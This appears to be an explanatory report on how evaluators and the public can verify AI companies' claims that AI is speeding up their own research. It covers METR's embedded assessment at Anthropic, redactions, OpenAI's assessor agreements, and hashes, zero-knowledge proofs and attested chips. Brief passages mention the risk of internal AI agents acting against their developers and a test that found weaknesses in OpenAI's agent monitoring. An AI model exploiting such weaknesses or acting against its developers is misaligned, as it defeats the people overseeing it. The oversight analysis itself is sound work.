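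Verifying pace requires companies to disclose the least secret information. Scores and dates reveal little about how a company trained its models, although rivals could learn from them how far ahead it is and might hurry as a result. The reports should cover every model that research staff use heavily, including any the company calls "exploratory". Outsiders would have to wait for enough data to detect a change in pace. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year, the pace doubles, and each score has a typical error of 2 points. After three months, the extra progress is 3.75 points, too close to the error of about 2.8 in the difference between two scores. After six months it is 7.5 points, and the doubling starts to stand out. Quarterly reports could reveal a doubling about six months after it began, whether or not the company released a model in that time.

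Information about what caused a faster pace is more sensitive. If a company revealed how much computing its agents use and what they work on, a competitor could learn where it expects the next gains to come from. An evaluator or agency could hold the details and publish only whether staff numbers and computing power grew fast enough to explain the faster pace. Toner and colleagues would also compare the computing used for experiments designed mainly by AI with the computing used for those designed mainly by people, which would be a more direct sign of who was steering the research.

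Compounding acceleration depends on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research effort so far. If quality has risen eightfold (three doublings) while total effort has risen fourfold (two doublings), *r* is 1.5 and a fully automated research effort would keep speeding up. But total effort has to include the work of AI agents, and there is no settled way to convert that into human work. If the agents contributed so much that total effort really rose sixteenfold, *r* would be only 0.75, which would imply a slowdown. A company should therefore report hours of human work separately from the computing used by agents, so that others can try different conversions.

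Someone has to collect all of this information before anyone can disclose it. METR advised the US government in March 2025 to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research. A rule that covers only existing measurements would reward developers that never make any, so it should name the measurements, set the dates and require companies to publish "not measured" for any they have not made. That entry would stop a company from presenting a lack of evidence as evidence that it had not crossed a threshold, though it would not show whether the company had. Small developers could share standard tests and software, which Chan and colleagues want third parties to build.

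## Outside evaluators with access to internal data

An outside evaluator can examine records that a company won't publish and report its conclusions publicly. An embedded evaluator does this while working inside the company. The most detailed example so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

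METR's team worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so assessing a company with about 5,000 employees took roughly half a year of one person's time. The team held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR says this data included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI sped up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

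This access let METR see where some numbers came from. For example, the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the autumn came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa. Someone who knew only the number might have given it far more weight.

METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had produced. Faking those scores would probably have taken several people, any of whom METR might have interviewed. An honest mistake, such as giving newer models better tools in a test, would be harder to notice. An evaluator with access to the models could look for mistakes by rerunning a random sample of tests. Suppose Larch, the invented company, hands over 200 scores and 20 are wrong. Rerunning 10 of the tests would give the evaluator about a two-in-three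 chance of finding at least one error, and rerunning 30 would give a 97 percent chance.

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data and remove any non-public information from the published text. Brinsa reports that the access nonetheless exceeded METR's expectations. METR could still take redacted information into account because it had seen it, whereas a declined request left it knowing no more than the public.

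Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but nobody outside knows what METR would have found.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work. A reviewer can catch a biased calculation, but not an awkward question that someone never asked in an interview. US law is stricter with accountants, barring a firm from auditing a listed company if the company's finance chief worked on that audit at the firm within the previous year. A similar rule for AI evaluators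 might be hard to keep, because AI companies want to hire the people best able to do this work.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

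Estimates of algorithmic progress would help a reader separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. The analysis of bottlenecks is relevant to whether the acceleration will continue, which is one of the conditions in Anthropic's policy. The forecasts may matter even more, because Anthropic relied partly on what it expected from future models when it announced in November that it had met its doubling threshold. METR had seen forecasts for a future model, but the public cannot compare them with the announcement.

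Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The reason is plausible, since a rival that learned which methods had brought the largest gains could focus on them. But it could also justify hiding almost any good evidence about what caused an acceleration. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

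METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic therefore couldn't remove evidence and leave readers thinking they had all of it. Some descriptions of the missing evidence are still vague, because METR found it hard to be specific without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

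The companies had been more open about a different danger, that AI agents inside them might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of this risk for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning. Except where the report noted otherwise, they redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A company can reveal that its agents sometimes misbehave without showing rivals how to train better ones, but it is much harder to explain why research has sped up without giving that away. This makes self-improvement thresholds unusually difficult for an evaluator to discuss in public.

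### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, citing the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. The company announced on October 15 that it had started to do so. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company computers and workspace, and could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analyses but can require some redactions.

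Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR follows the financial criterion by taking no fees, but it cannot do this kind of work without access from Anthropic.

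Earlier, OpenAI mostly had outsiders test models. Since GPT-4, it has supported independent evaluations of early versions before release. In mid-November 2026, it announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive people; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop tools for understanding how models work.

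| | METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Anthropic's continuing terms for METR | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or begun | August 12 | October 15 | Mid-November |
| Scope | The pace of AI research and AI's part in it | Risk assessment | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Right to publish | METR controls the conclusions | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
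| Redactions | Any non-public information | Narrow ones | Confidential information |

Anthropic's continuing terms seem less restrictive than those of the autumn assessment, though much depends on who decides whether a redaction is "narrow". OpenAI can also ask an assessor to delay publication. METR published its Anthropic assessment only a week after the work ended, but a longer delay would hide progress from the public, as a release lag does.

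The scope of an evaluation can matter more than the evaluator's access. An assessor could work at OpenAI for years and never measure its acceleration factor if the agreement covered only, say, how the company monitors its agents. In an exercise METR described in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The findings apply to the system as it was up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected production, but METR has not verified this. An evaluator with continuing access could check the fixes.

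METR now works inside two rival companies, so it could in principle measure both with the same method, which isn't possible using each company's own figures. But having access to both also makes METR an attractive target for thieves. In August, it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but a company that wants to share less can cite such incidents as a reason.

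### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to explain what the records mean. On October 9, about a month before announcing its agreements with the four assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

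The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

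Without the messages and the results of the investigation, an outsider can't tell which account is right. Both may be partly right, because someone whose job includes talking to METR could still share more than the company had authorised. OpenAI wasn't opposed to all access for METR, since it soon signed an agreement with the group. But an employee who reads about the case may well decide to tell an evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI and Anthropic could make staff less afraid to talk by stating in writing what they may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish them for honest answers.

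Candid interviews can reveal disagreements that evaluators would miss if employees only repeated the official view. The staff METR interviewed at Anthropic, for example, disagreed about how much AI had contributed to the company's faster progress.

### How much to trust a verdict without the evidence

METR has examined Anthropic's claim about its pace of progress, but everyone else still has to take METR's word for it. METR has less to gain from a particular answer than a company about to sell shares, and it has been willing to criticise Anthropic publicly. It objected to the company's August statement that AI had not yet doubled its pace, and in May it criticised the staff survey in an earlier risk report. METR published the original and updated versions of its May review, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed as Anthropic revised the report.

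These were mild tests of METR's independence, because it agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody knows what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that might prevent a major Anthropic release. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

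The complaint about staff is the easiest to fix, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. The social ties are a reason for caution, but METR's record of criticism is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic wants. The argument about authority, which Gyges made in September, is the strongest, and Anthropic's decision to drop the check on computing power is consistent with it.

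A verdict can be informative even if the evaluator is sometimes wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that Larch has doubled its pace. An evaluator reports a doubling 80 percent of the time when it has happened, and 20 percent of the time when it hasn't. If the evaluator reports a doubling, that raises the chance to 80 percent. If the evaluator is so dependent on Larch that it would report a doubling 60 percent of the time when there hasn't been one, the same report raises the chance only to 57 percent.

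Readers have to guess at such error rates for METR's finding. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing all the evidence would therefore let more experts debate the answer, but might not settle it.

### Ways to make the verdict stronger

A second evaluator could examine the same records and reach its own conclusion before seeing the first one's. In the Larch example, if a second evaluator with the same 80 and 20 percent rates also reported a doubling, the chance that the doubling was real would rise from 80 to 94 percent, provided their errors were independent. But if half of each evaluator's false alarms came from misleading company data that would fool both, the chance would rise only to 85 percent. The second evaluator should therefore choose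 its own data and rerun some tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

A legal right of access would let evaluators see what a company refuses to show. Amodei's comparison with banking is only partly apt, because US bank examiners, unlike METR, have a legal right to see a company's records. But examiners generally keep their findings confidential, while METR publishes. An evaluator that had this legal right and could publish its findings would be better than either. Congress can already subpoena records, and Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic's, partly to see METR's full report. A subpoena would probably produce the redacted evidence, but not measurements the company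 never made.

Companies could also let evaluators give a government agency an unredacted version of every report, so that the agency could tell whether the public version gave a fair impression. Anthropic justified the redactions as protecting information from competitors. A government agency isn't a competitor, although it might leak the information.

Cryptography could help with a narrower problem, proving which model produced a result. The tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the file gives a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the contents. If Larch publishes the hash of a model's weights in January and gives an evaluator the weights in June, the evaluator can recalculate the hash and confirm that Larch had exactly that model in January. The same method works for other files. If OpenAI had posted the hash of its proof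 of the local smoothing conjecture on October 18, when it says it had the proof, anyone could have confirmed the date later without learning anything about the proof in the meantime.

A hash doesn't show that a particular answer came from those weights. A company can show this with a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince an evaluator that the model with the published hash gave a certain answer to a certain question, without revealing the weights. Producing the proof takes much more computing than producing the answer. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, so an evaluator might demand proofs for only a random sample of test runs.

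A cheaper method uses chips that can sign a statement about the software they are running, with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. The evaluator has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the machine, but a company has physical control of its machines. In 2025, researchers extracted keys from protected Intel and AMD systems by attaching equipment to their memory, in an attack called TEE.fail.

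Even a perfect proof that Larch tested model A does not rule out that the company has a better model B. Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory, and the company would have to show inspectors a training run that accounted for each hash. This could expose a hidden model, but only if inspectors knew about all the company's chips. The six METR staff at Anthropic may have a simpler way to check. They can see which models appear in the company's internal tools and ask researchers which ones they use.
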